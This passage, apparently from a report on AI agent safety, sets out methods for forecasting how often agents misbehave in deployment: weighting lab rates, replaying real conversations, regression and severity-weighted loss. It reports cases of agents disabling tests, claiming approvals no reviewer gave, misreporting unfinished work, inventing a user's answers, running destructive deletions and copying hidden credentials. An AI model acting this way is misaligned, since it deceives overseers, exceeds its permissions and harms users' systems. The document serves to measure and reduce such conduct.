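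Applying one "impossible" rate to every defective task can therefore cause a large error. Suppose that 10% of a company's defective tasks have contradictory tests, 60% lack a credential and 30% ask for something that can't exist. If the harm rates are 76%, 10% and 20% respectively, the rate for the whole group is 0.1 × 76% + 0.6 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 19.6%. Using 76% for every task would give a rate almost four times too high. The 10% and 20% are invented, and the real rates would have to come from something other than a test of contradictory code.

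Laboratory obstacles are also simpler than real ones. A researcher may remove one file and leave everything else working, while in real use a service may fail for a minute, return an unclear error and then recover. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour, so a test in which every other tool works perfectly may give too low a rate. But an agent that retries after a temporary failure may finish the job properly, which it could not do in a test where the obstacle is permanent.

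### Conditions for using a laboratory rate

The most direct way to make a test resemble deployment is to build it from deployment. A company could apply Cheng and colleagues' method of removing needed tools to tasks that its agent has completed, and rerun them in its own product on a copy of its systems. Whatever its source, a laboratory harm rate should meet these conditions before anyone multiplies it by a deployment share:

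- The model, instructions, harness and reasoning setting match the product. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found that more reasoning slightly increased cheating, by amounts that differed between models.
- The agent can stop or ask for help as easily as in the product, and stopping has the same consequences.
- The agent has the same number of attempts and the same information about how many remain, or the test records harms and stops at each attempt.
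- The same unauthorised actions are within reach, and the test counts blocked attempts separately from successful ones.
- The limits on the agent's behaviour stay visible for as long as they do in real jobs.
- The obstacles occur in the same proportions as in real use, or each kind has its own rate and its own share.
- The harm rate is similar in runs with and without signs that the model suspects a test.

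A rate that fails one condition may still be useful as a limit. If the test had no exit and the product has one, but everything else matches, the laboratory rate is probably too high and can serve as an upper limit. If the test allowed fewer attempts than the product does, the rate can serve as a lower limit, provided a longer allowance doesn't change how the agent behaves early on. A test that both lacked an exit and allowed fewer attempts gives neither limit, because the first difference raises the rate and the second lowers it. A test that models recognise also gives neither, unless the analyst knows how recognising it changes their behaviour.

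## Checking the estimate against real traffic, and replaying traffic in place of weights

A weighted estimate forecasts how often an agent will misbehave in real use, so one way to check it is to measure misconduct in real sessions. Such measurements now exist for coding agents, though they allow only a rough check. OpenAI has also developed a method that forecasts misconduct without weights, by having a new model respond to conversations users have had with an older model.

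### Severe misconduct in real coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study by the research organisation Transluce of about 8,600 coding sessions. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding logs, and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents. Transluce used a language model to check the sessions for two behaviours, overselling success and weakening review. An agent oversells success when it describes its work as more complete or better tested than the transcript supports. It weakens review when it disables, skips or games a check on its own work without the user's permission. A case is severe if the misconduct was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into a live product.

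| Severe behaviour | SWE-chat | Transluce's own traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling success | 1.8% of 4,788 sessions | 0.1% of 3,627 sessions |
| Weakening review | 1.9% of 4,990 sessions | 0.0% of 3,671 sessions |

In the severe cases, agents merged code into a project's main version without authorisation, claimed approvals that no reviewer had given, or disabled tests after reasoning that they shouldn't. At least one case began with a blocked task. The agent was supposed to interview the user about a set of decisions, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned an empty answer 16 times. The agent made up the user's choices, saved them in a file for other agents to rely on, and never mentioned the fault.

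To build the judge, Zhang's team gave Claude Fable a short description of each behaviour and some annotated transcripts, and Fable drafted a rubric that the team revised by hand. They tried the rubrics on 100 random sessions, read the cases flagged as severe, and rewrote the rubrics where needed. GPT-5.6 Sol then gave the strongest argument against each severe flag and decided whether to overturn it. The team read the disagreements and revised the rubrics again. Claude Opus 5 did the final judging.

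This procedure mainly guards against false alarms, and it counts uncertain cases as not severe. The judge probably missed some real cases, since Zhang found that lies by omission were hard to spot without checking the whole transcript. The true rates in SWE-chat are therefore more likely to be above 2% than far below it.

These figures may still be a poor guide to other users. A single developer accounted for almost half of the roughly 95 severe cases of weakened review in SWE-chat, possibly because this developer's projects had explicit review rules for agents to break. The remaining cases amount to about 1% of sessions. Many other sessions had no review for an agent to weaken. In Transluce's own traffic, the rounded percentages correspond to at most one severe case of weakened review and two to five of overselling.

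OpenAI also monitors its employees' coding agents. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports no actions by GPT-5.6 Sol at the highest severity level, which covers steps in a broader misaligned plan. It describes the number of less serious cases as low.

### Working backwards from the measured rate

Suppose that every severe case of weakened review in SWE-chat happened on an impossible task, and that agents did this on 54% of such tasks, which was GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting version of SWE-bench. The share of sessions with an impossible task would then be

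0.019 / 0.54 = 3.5%

If some of the cases happened on other tasks, the share would be lower, so 3.5% is an upper limit on the share at this harm rate. That limit is compatible with the 1.5% of issues that were impossible in three Python projects. At a harm rate of 54%, a share of 1.5% would produce severe cases in 0.8% of sessions, a little under half the measured rate.

The limit depends heavily on the two numbers used to calculate it. GPT-5 cheated on only 9% of the same tasks when it had an easy way to stop, and dividing by 9% raises the limit to 21%. Keeping the original divisor but using the rate from Transluce's own traffic, which was below 0.05%, lowers the limit to less than 0.1%.

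The calculation is only an illustration, because the two studies count different things. ImpossibleBench counts any pass on a test that contradicts the specification, however minor the consequences. In Zhang's study, skipping a check often doesn't count as severe if a person will still review the code. Including milder cases would raise the measured rate and therefore the limit.

Many severe cases probably had nothing to do with impossible tasks. Zhang found that agents often skipped a required review because they considered the change too small to need one, and called this "pragmatic" or "expedient". An agent can do that on a feasible task. Excluding these cases would lower the limit.

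The units differ too. ImpossibleBench gives a rate per task, but a SWE-chat session may contain several tasks. If each session contained five tasks and at most one of them was impossible, 3.5% of sessions would correspond to 0.7% of tasks.

A better check is possible because the SWE-chat transcripts are public. The judge recorded whether an agent misbehaved but not whether its task was feasible, so someone would need to classify the 95 or so severe cases and a random sample of sessions as blocked, impossible or ordinary. They could then calculate a relative risk in the same way as for incident reports.

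### How replay works

In the method that Williams and colleagues call deployment simulation, a developer takes these steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour with an automated audit.
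4. Fix the grading instructions for each known kind of misbehaviour, and count how often it occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

The method needs no explicit weights because a random sample already contains each class of task in about the right proportion. Suppose the sample has *N* conversations, of which *n*₁ belong to class 1, and the new model misbehaves in *x*₁ of those. The estimated share of class 1 is *n*₁/*N* and its estimated harm rate is *x*₁/*n*₁. Multiplying them gives *x*₁/*N*, so the size of the class cancels out. Adding up all the classes gives

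*R* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) / *N*

which is simply the number of harmful responses divided by the size of the sample. Nobody has to define a blocked task, count blocked tasks or sort conversations into classes. Musa's call-forwarding tests worked the same way.

Replay also makes a test harder to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. Replay can also reveal a harm that nobody had thought to measure, because an audit searches the responses for anything unusual. GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues found that replay would have caught this behaviour before the model's release.

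The forecast is a rate per response, so anyone who wants a rate per task still has to convert it.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven concerned forbidden content, such as hate or sexual material, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the best evidence because the researchers fixed them before looking at the outcomes, whereas they made the forecasts for earlier models in retrospect. However, they had improved the method after GPT-5.4's release.

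They compared replay with OpenAI's existing test of hard prompts, which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covers nine kinds of forbidden content across three releases. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these and the hard prompts in seven. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where the test found no failures in any model and so could not predict a change. Without those three cases, replay was right in nine of ten and the hard prompts in seven.

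Predicting the exact rate was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 responses would typically mean a real rate of about 7 or 15. For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no better overall than assuming each behaviour would stay as common as it was with GPT-5.2. Replay did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse.

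These four behaviours show both the strengths and the weaknesses of replay. The rates are per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Claiming unfinished work was complete | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Stating facts it had reason to think were false | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

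Replay almost exactly predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools, which a forecast of no change would have missed. But calculator hacking also tripled, and replay had predicted that it would become rarer, so that forecast was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

Replay beat the assumption of no change on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only three of the nine that changed less. Replay is still useful, because a developer mainly wants warning of large changes. But the developer doesn't know before the release which behaviours will change that much, so can't use replay only for those.

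### Where the errors came from

A replay forecast can be wrong because users bring different requests to the new model, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from both its own deployment and GPT-5.2's:

real rate / forecast = (real rate / replay on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (replay on GPT-5.4's conversations / replay on GPT-5.2's conversations)

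The first factor on the right compares the same model on the same kind of traffic, so it measures how well the replay reproduced the product. The second factor changes only the conversations, with the model and replay conditions fixed, so it measures the effect of a changed mix of requests.

The largest errors came mostly from poorly reproduced conditions. If the conditions had been reproduced perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. For calculator hacking, poor reproduction must therefore have caused an error of at least eightfold. Williams and colleagues suspect this happened mainly because they generated the replayed responses with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT. They have since corrected this. In later tests with GPT-5.5, OpenAI measured a median error from this source of 1.2-fold for forbidden content and 1.5-fold for misaligned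 behaviour.

In the weighted sum, an outdated mix of requests corresponds to wrong deployment shares, and poorly reproduced conditions correspond to a laboratory harm rate that doesn't hold in deployment. Given this result, a developer who has measured the shares in the previous model's traffic should probably worry more about the harm rates than the shares.

Shares can still matter a lot for an outsider who estimates them from issue trackers rather than from a sample of real requests. In the earlier worked example, the blocked share caused most of the uncertainty because it was a rough estimate that could be off by a factor of three. Replay starts from a sample of real requests, so its error comes only from how the mix changes between one model and the next. The 2.5-fold figure comes from chats, though, and the mix of tasks that people give to agents may change faster.

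Rates of misbehaviour varied from week to week within a single model's deployment, and the typical variation was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Updates to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations, and the same advice applies to deployment shares.

### Replaying the work of agents

The forecasts above exclude Codex sessions. Agent sessions are harder to replay because they may include hundreds of tool calls, many of which change something outside the conversation. The files and services they used may also have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harms that the replay is meant to forecast.

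Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees and gave the simulator four aids: the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. To check realism, they showed a model the real and replayed versions of each session and asked it to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the replay 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, which is about what guessing would give.

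The original transcript is especially important for blocked tasks, because it lets the simulator return the same error if a service was down or refused access in the original session. Such failures often lead to misbehaviour, so a simulator that always returned a plausible result would turn blocked tasks into ordinary ones and make the forecast too low.

The transcript helps less when the new model takes a different route. Suppose the old model met a refusal and stopped, while the new one looks for another credential. The transcript doesn't show whether that credential would have worked, so the simulator has to guess. Replay can measure how often a model attempts something unauthorised (*a* in Bouke's formula *e* = *a* × *b*), but the share of attempts that succeed (*b*) depends partly on the simulator.

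The sample may also contain too few blocked tasks. It includes only sessions for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code, and a missing permission or an unreachable server may be more common in work that depends on other systems.

There is some evidence that replay works for agents. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex sessions, its misbehaviour rates were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones. OpenAI later used replay to forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave as a coding agent inside the company. The replay predicted that misconduct of the second-highest severity would be more frequent than with GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real internal use found increases of similar size. This was a less demanding test than the one for ChatGPT, because some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

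Two of the three examples of real misconduct that OpenAI published with this forecast began with an obstacle. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol had permission to delete three virtual machines but could not find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others. In the other, a job could not read its files in cloud storage, and the agent copied login credentials from hidden caches to get it running again. OpenAI chose these examples, so they don't show what share of misconduct begins this way. Replaying such sessions would still test how a new model handles the same obstacles.

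### Replay with public conversations

Outsiders without access to private traffic can replay public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, collected in 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for OpenAI's own recent traffic. Estimates from WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

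Most outsiders also can't read a model's reasoning, and seeing that reasoning helps a grader recognise dishonesty. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviours from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be due to chance.

Public chat data is a poor substitute for data on agents' work. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) looked separately at six behaviours most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and claiming unfinished work was complete. Errors were about 37 times larger for these than for the other behaviours. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, so few can resemble a long job with many tools.

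Sheahan and Carroll call for public collections of agent sessions that developers have checked against their private traffic. SWE-chat is an obvious candidate because its logs come with the developers' code, but its sessions would also need realistic simulated tools. The large difference between SWE-chat and Transluce's traffic also suggests the forecasts might not apply to other groups of users.

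### Regression on test scores

A third method uses past releases to learn how test scores relate to rates in real use. Williams and colleagues used it to turn results on the hard prompts into forecasts. For each kind of forbidden content, they fitted the line

log(real rate) = *α* × log(test rate) + *β*

to the results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and then used GPT-5.4's test rate to predict its real rate.

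This method also avoids measuring the deployment share. Suppose that all of a certain harm comes from one class of task with share *w*, and that the harm rate in deployment is always *t* times the rate in the test. The real rate is then *w* × *t* × test rate, and taking logarithms gives

log(real rate) = log(test rate) + log(*wt*)

This is the fitted line with *α* = 1 and *β* = log(*wt*). *β* therefore accounts for both the deployment share and the difference between laboratory and deployment, without anyone measuring either. It stays valid only while both remain the same from one release to the next. If ordinary tasks cause much of the harm, a test of blocked tasks may predict the total poorly.

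The regression fitted a line with two unknowns to only three earlier models, and some of its forecasts were far off. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the hard prompts about non-violent crime, so the regression forecast 0.7 cases per 100,000 responses. Replay forecast 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4. For harassment, the regression's forecast of 48 was closer than replay's 37 to the real rate of 63. Replay was better in six of the nine categories. It had been better in eight before Williams and colleagues corrected a mistake in the regression. They made the correction after seeing the results, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the original plan would have provided.

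To apply regression to blocked tasks, a developer would need several models' scores on a test such as ImpossibleBench and the same models' rates of misconduct in real use. Zhang's study can't supply the real-use rates, because each model in it worked on a different, non-random set of tasks. A difference in misconduct between two models could come entirely from what users asked them to do.

### Choosing between the methods

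| | Weighting | Regression | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Share and harm rate of each class | Test scores and real harm rates for several earlier models | Recent conversations and, for agents, a realistic copy of their tools |
| Who can use it | Anyone with a suitable test and an estimate of the shares | Mainly developers, unless they publish real rates | Mainly developers; outsiders can use public chats |
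| Rare blocked tasks | The test can include as many as needed, but their share is uncertain | Included only through their effect on the overall rate | Included in their real proportion, so a small sample has few |
| Main source of error | Unknown shares, and laboratory rates that don't hold in deployment | Too few earlier models, and changes between releases | Conditions that differ from the real product |

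A large developer can usually get a better forecast from replay than from weighting, because its logs contain the right mix of tasks. OpenAI estimates that its version of replay can't measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a model misbehaves on 10% of blocked tasks, replay could measure the misbehaviour as long as at least one message in 20,000 leads to a blocked task. The estimates from usage logs are far higher, at 0.4% of turns or more.

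A smaller company may have only 2,000 past tasks to replay. If 1% are blocked, it has 20 blocked tasks, and a model that misbehaves on 10% of them would do so about twice, which is too few to measure the rate precisely. The company could instead build several hundred blocked tasks, measure the harm rate on those, and use its logs only to estimate what share of real tasks are blocked.

Weighting is also better at showing what to fix. Replay may forecast that an agent will misbehave on 0.2% of tasks, but the developer would have to classify the harmful cases to find out whether they came from blocked tasks or ordinary ones.

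OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists replay as one of several methods, alongside fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, and audits that try to provoke misbehaviour.

### Oversampling risky tasks

Williams and colleagues propose measuring rarer harms by oversampling the conversations in which misbehaviour is likely and reweighting the results, as in the tests of automated cars. For blocked tasks, this method would combine replay with weighting.

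Suppose a developer has a log of a million tasks, and a judge flags 10,000 of them, or 1%, as probably blocked. The developer replays 5,000 flagged tasks and 5,000 others. The new model misbehaves on 500 of the flagged tasks (10%) and five of the others (0.1%). The raw rate is 505 in 10,000, or about 5%, but flagged tasks make up half of this sample and only 1% of the log. Weighting each group by its share of the log gives

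0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.2%

so the raw rate was about 25 times too high.

The judge doesn't have to be accurate for this to work, because the groups are "flagged" and "not flagged", and the developer knows exactly how many tasks in the log fall into each. A blocked task that the judge misses can still be sampled from the unflagged group, where it counts with the correct weight. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. This is a major advantage over estimating the share of blocked tasks from a judge's flags, where a specificity of 95% instead of 97% cut the result to a third.

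Oversampling flagged tasks doesn't always make the estimate of total harm more precise, however. In this example, the estimate of harm from flagged tasks is about seven times as precise as it would be with 10,000 tasks drawn at random. But the estimate for the other tasks becomes less precise, because the developer replays only half as many of them, and the total ends up about as uncertain as before. An even split between flagged and other tasks makes sense for a developer who wants to compare two models, or two sets of instructions, on blocked tasks. The total is most precise when only about 9% of the replayed tasks are flagged.

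Oversampling or using a larger log cannot supply tasks that users have never given an agent. Williams and colleagues point out that a new model with new abilities or tools may cause harms that old conversations don't reveal, so developers still need tests designed to look for them.

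## Severity, many agents and changing use: when the average misleads

The expected harm rate counts every harm equally, whether an agent exaggerates how well it tested a small change or deletes a customer database. Because it averages over tasks and time, it also doesn't show whether harms occur one at a time or a hundred at once, or whether last month's rate still holds.

### Adding severity to the formula

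To include severity, multiply each term of the sum by *s*, the average loss from one harm in that class:

*L* = *w*₁*h*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ*s*ₙ

*L* is the expected loss per task. In this invented example, a company uses model B, which misbehaves on 10% of blocked tasks and 0.5% of ordinary ones. The agent can write to a live database on a few of the blocked tasks.

| Class | Share of tasks | Harm rate | Loss per harm | Expected loss per task |
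|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.99% | 0.5% | $50 | $0.25 |
| Blocked, limited access | 1% | 10% | $200 | $0.20 |
| Blocked, live database | 0.01% | 10% | $500,000 | $5.00 |

The database class makes up one in 10,000 tasks and about one in 600 of the harms, but it accounts for 92% of the expected loss of $5.45.

The company would probably not see this in its own records. If it runs 20,000 tasks a year, it has an 82% chance of seeing no database harm that year, and its losses would then average about $0.45 per task, a twelfth of the true figure. Testing the database class directly helps but requires many runs. After 299 runs without harm, the true harm rate could still be 1%, and at that rate the class would add $0.50 per task, more than the other two classes combined.

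*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) adapts a similar product from the formula banks use for expected loan losses. It multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", meaning how far the damage can spread. Severity depends partly on how much of the damage someone can detect and repair. If a company detects 80% of harms and can reverse 90% of the damage from those, 28% of the damage remains. Nobody can reverse an agent's leak of private data, so all of the damage from it remains.

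Nagaraj and Lee also warn that these factors tend to rise together. Suppose half of the tasks in a class have a harm rate of 2% and a loss of $100 per harm, and the other half have a harm rate of 18% and a loss of $10,000 per harm. The expected loss is $901 per task. Multiplying the average harm rate of 10% by the average of the two losses, $5,050, gives only $505. The product is correct only if *s* is the average loss over harms, because most harms happen on the costlier tasks.

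A single total also requires a common unit. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible way to convert an exposed customer record into dollars or into a compliance breach, so they keep the kinds of harm separate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a single scale that scores violations 0.25, 0.5 or 1 by severity. On this scale, an agent that commits minor violations on 4% of tasks has the same expected severity as one that commits the worst kind on 1%. Partly for this reason, the paper leaves safety out of its overall reliability score and reports it separately.

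Severe actions can look rarer than they are when their rate is measured over a small unit, such as a single tool call. Anthropic had Claude classify almost a million tool calls made through its API, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a job with 40 tool calls would contain 0.32 irreversible actions on average. Most irreversible actions are probably routine, since Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer.

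### Representative tasks or rare hard cases

Evaluators disagree about which tasks to test. Some think they should test agents on a representative sample of real tasks, because the results predict what users will meet. Williams and colleagues argue that hand-picked hard prompts are a deliberately skewed selection of possible requests, so failures on them are weak evidence of how often users will see a failure. A random sample can also reveal harms that no test designer thought of.

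The other position is that evaluators should seek out rare, hard cases, because an average over ordinary tasks can hide a disaster. Williams and colleagues themselves note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million. The chance of missing it is about 90%. An average can also hide a task on which an agent always misbehaves. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run of one particular task from another set.

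Nagaraj and Lee recommend reverse stress testing, a method from banking. The evaluator starts with an unacceptable outcome, such as a deleted database, and works backwards to the conditions that could cause it. This avoids listing every dangerous situation in advance. But it doesn't show how likely those conditions are, so a developer could spend months on a scenario that never occurs.

The choice between a representative sample and a stress test depends largely on how severe the worst harm could be. If harms are frequent and of similar severity, a representative sample gives the best estimate of the total. If a single harm would be unacceptable, a low average rate gives little reassurance. Many evaluators want both kinds of test, and Williams and colleagues call stress tests crucial for rare, severe risks.

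*Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) proposes choosing test scenarios by how often similar situations arise in use and how serious a failure would be. In the formula, that means prioritizing classes where *w* × *s* is large. In the example above, this product is about $50 for both ordinary tasks and database tasks, although ordinary tasks are almost 10,000 times as common. Both classes therefore deserve careful testing, while the other blocked tasks, at $2, matter much less.

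Each kind of test should report enough for a reader to combine it with the other:

| | Representative test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | Harm rate per task, by severity | Harm rate for each scenario, not only the average |
| How tasks were chosen | Whose tasks, from which dates, and what was excluded | Why each scenario was included, and whether it has a permitted solution |
| What the test cannot show | The highest rate compatible with seeing no harm, about 3 divided by the number of tasks | How common the scenario is, or the share at which it would change a decision |

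Researchers can sometimes estimate rare risks from a smaller representative sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability *p* that a model will respond harmfully to a given request, even if no sampled response was harmful. They convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. The upper end of this plot is usually close to a straight line, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate how likely the worst request in a much larger set is to produce a harmful response.

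When 900 requests were used to forecast the worst of up to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as the real ones. Applying it to agents would also take a lot of compute if every task needed many long runs.

### Many agents at once

Let *F* be the chance that one agent causes harm at some point during its task. The chance that it does not is 1 − *F*. If *N* agents work independently, the chance that none of them causes harm is (1 − *F*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one does is

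1 − (1 − *F*)^*N*

If 100 independent agents each have a 1% chance of causing harm (*F* = 1%), the chance that at least one does is 63%. Bouke points out that agents that can't communicate may still not be independent, because they may share a model, an environment or a difficult task. Without independence, the chance that at least one causes harm could be anywhere from 1% to 100%.

Suppose a company gives 100 copies of one model the same impossible task, perhaps to pick the best result. The average harm rate is 1% in each row of this table, but the rate varies between tasks in different ways:

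| How the harm rate varies between tasks | Chance that at least one copy causes harm | Average number of harms when there are any |
|---|---|---|
| 1% on every task | 63% | 1.6 |
| 10% on one task in ten, 0% on the rest | 10% | 10 |
| 100% on one task in 100, 0% on the rest | 1% | 100 |

In every row, the expected number of harms is one. When the harm rate varies more between tasks, an incident is less likely but much larger. If the company instead gave each copy a different, randomly chosen task, the chance of at least one harm would be 63% in all three cases, provided nothing else linked the agents. Matter's software projects, where two models faked a package in every run, resemble the bottom row. Khurdi's approval task, where harm rates ranged from 6% to 75%, falls between the extremes.

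Sharing a model also makes agents fail together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested pairs of agents in which the first hands its work to the second. When both agents were copies of the same Mistral model, both broke the task's requirements on 36.3% of tasks, more than the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. At least one failed on about 40% of tasks, less than the 62% expected under independence.

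Double failures matter most when a company uses one agent to check another. If the checker is a copy of the agent it checks, it will miss many more errors than you would expect from their separate failure rates. Some of this dependence between the two agents' failures may come from the handover itself, but the dependence fell significantly when Bhardwaj and colleagues used a different model for the second agent. Choosing that model from another vendor made no further significant difference.

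*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found similar dependence among forecasting agents. Errors by copies of the same model had an average correlation *ρ* of 0.68, and errors by different models had one of 0.40. The number of independent forecasters that *N* correlated ones are worth is roughly

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Ten copies of one model are therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models about 2.2. With a correlation of 0.68, even a thousand copies would be worth only about 1.5. These figures are based on ordinary forecasting errors, and the correlation between rare harmful actions could be higher or lower.

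Agents that can communicate may also change one another's behaviour, as they did on the message board before the Hugging Face attack. Suppose each agent that misbehaves leads an average of *m* others to do the same. If *m* is below 1, one initial case leads to an average of 1/(1 − *m*) cases in total, which is two when *m* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If *m* is above 1, misconduct can spread through most of the group. Nagaraj and Lee find a similar threshold in their model of connected agents, and recommend dividing agents into separate groups to limit the spread. Separate groups that share a model are still at risk, because a fault in the model can affect all of them at once.

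### How deployment shares change

People are giving agents longer tasks. In Claude Code, the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from about 25 minutes in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes by January 2026. Anthropic notes that the increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' habits and the product changed as well as the models. The figure then fell somewhat, possibly because the number of users doubled. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout.

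Such long turns are too rare to affect the average harm rate much, but they may matter for the expected loss because people supervise complex work less closely. On Anthropic's API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for complex ones.

The tasks have changed too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates that the value of a typical Claude Code task rose by about 25% between October 2025 and April 2026, based on what similar work would cost on a freelance marketplace. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, such as deploying or configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%.

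Operating software often requires credentials and access to live systems, so agents doing this work may be blocked more often. Suppose agents are blocked in 0.5% of code-fixing sessions, 3% of operating sessions and 1% of all others. The change in mix would raise the overall blocked share from 1.1% to 1.3%. If the loss per harm also rose in line with the value of the work, the expected loss from blocked tasks would rise by about half in seven months, even if the agent's harm rate stayed the same.

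Misbehaviour rates in ChatGPT typically varied more during one model's deployment than between adjacent models, though Williams and colleagues found the opposite for the quarter of behaviours with the largest variation. Changes in what users ask do not explain all of this variation, but a developer that estimates harm rates only at release could easily miss changes of similar size between releases.

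Better models can do more tasks, but they can also attract harder requests. Suppose a user assigns 1,000 tasks, and 50 of them (5%) are beyond the model. A new model can do 30 of those 50, which cuts the share to 2%. Impressed, the user adds 200 harder tasks, of which 40 are beyond the new model. It now fails on 60 of 1,200 tasks, so the share is back to 5% and the number of failures has risen from 50 to 60. Users may also assign more truly impossible tasks if they come to expect that the agent can do anything.

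A change in the blocked share can also hide an improvement. At a blocked share of 1%, model B has an expected harm rate of 0.60%. If a new version halves its harm rate on blocked tasks while the blocked share doubles to 2%, the expected harm rate barely changes, to 0.59%. The company might conclude that the new version is no safer. Recording the shares and the harm rate for each class of task separately would show both changes.

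### Three ways to reduce risk

A developer can reduce any of the three factors in each term of the expected loss. Screening requests can lower the share of blocked tasks that reach the agent, making it easy for the agent to stop can lower the harm rate, and limiting the agent's permissions can lower the loss.

#### Screening tasks

The computer-use system described in *CURA* has a feasibility gate, a language model that inspects files, windows and web pages before the agent changes anything. The gate either refuses the task as infeasible or passes its findings to a planner. It refused 20 of 27 infeasible tasks (74%) and none of the feasible ones. A correct refusal cost less than one cent on average, while an infeasible task that got through cost 37 cents.

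If a gate refuses a share *r* of blocked tasks and never refuses an ordinary one, the expected harm rate becomes

*R* = *w*(1 − *r*)*h*₁ + (1 − *w*)*h*₀

with *h*₁ and *h*₀ again the harm rates on blocked and ordinary tasks. At a blocked share of 1%, models A and B both start at about 0.60%. With *r* = 74%, A's rate falls to 0.23% and B's only to 0.52%, because most of B's harm comes from ordinary tasks.

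The gate could help A less if it mainly catches tasks on which the agent would have stopped anyway. If A misbehaved on every blocked task that got through, as CURA's agent did, its rate would be 0.36%, still 40% lower than without a gate.

A gate that refused none of the 334 feasible tasks in this test could still have a true false-refusal rate as high as 0.9%. At that rate, if 100 of 10,000 real tasks were blocked, the gate would refuse 74 blocked tasks and about 88 feasible ones. More than half of its refusals would be wrong.

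The gate can also make changes itself, because it has tools for clicking and typing. In one case it left a temporary file and an open application behind. On 14 tasks, it ran out of turns and passed the task as feasible by default.

#### Making it easy to stop

In ImpossibleBench, giving GPT-5 an easy way to stop cut its cheating from 54% to 9%, but that may not be enough for every agent. CURA's main agent had a tool for declaring failure and never used it in about 9,100 calls. A much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, declared failure on 142 of the same 361 tasks. Developers should therefore check how often their agents stop on blocked tasks, and may also need to change the agents' instructions or training.

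#### Limiting permissions

Limiting permissions is especially important for harm that nobody can undo. Nagaraj and Lee prove that, if review cannot intercept an irreversible action, no amount of detection or repair can bring its risk within a strict limit. The proof depends heavily on that assumption, and requiring a person's approval before such an action would avoid the problem. CURA's alarm detected 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the task ended, but the harm may already have happened by then.

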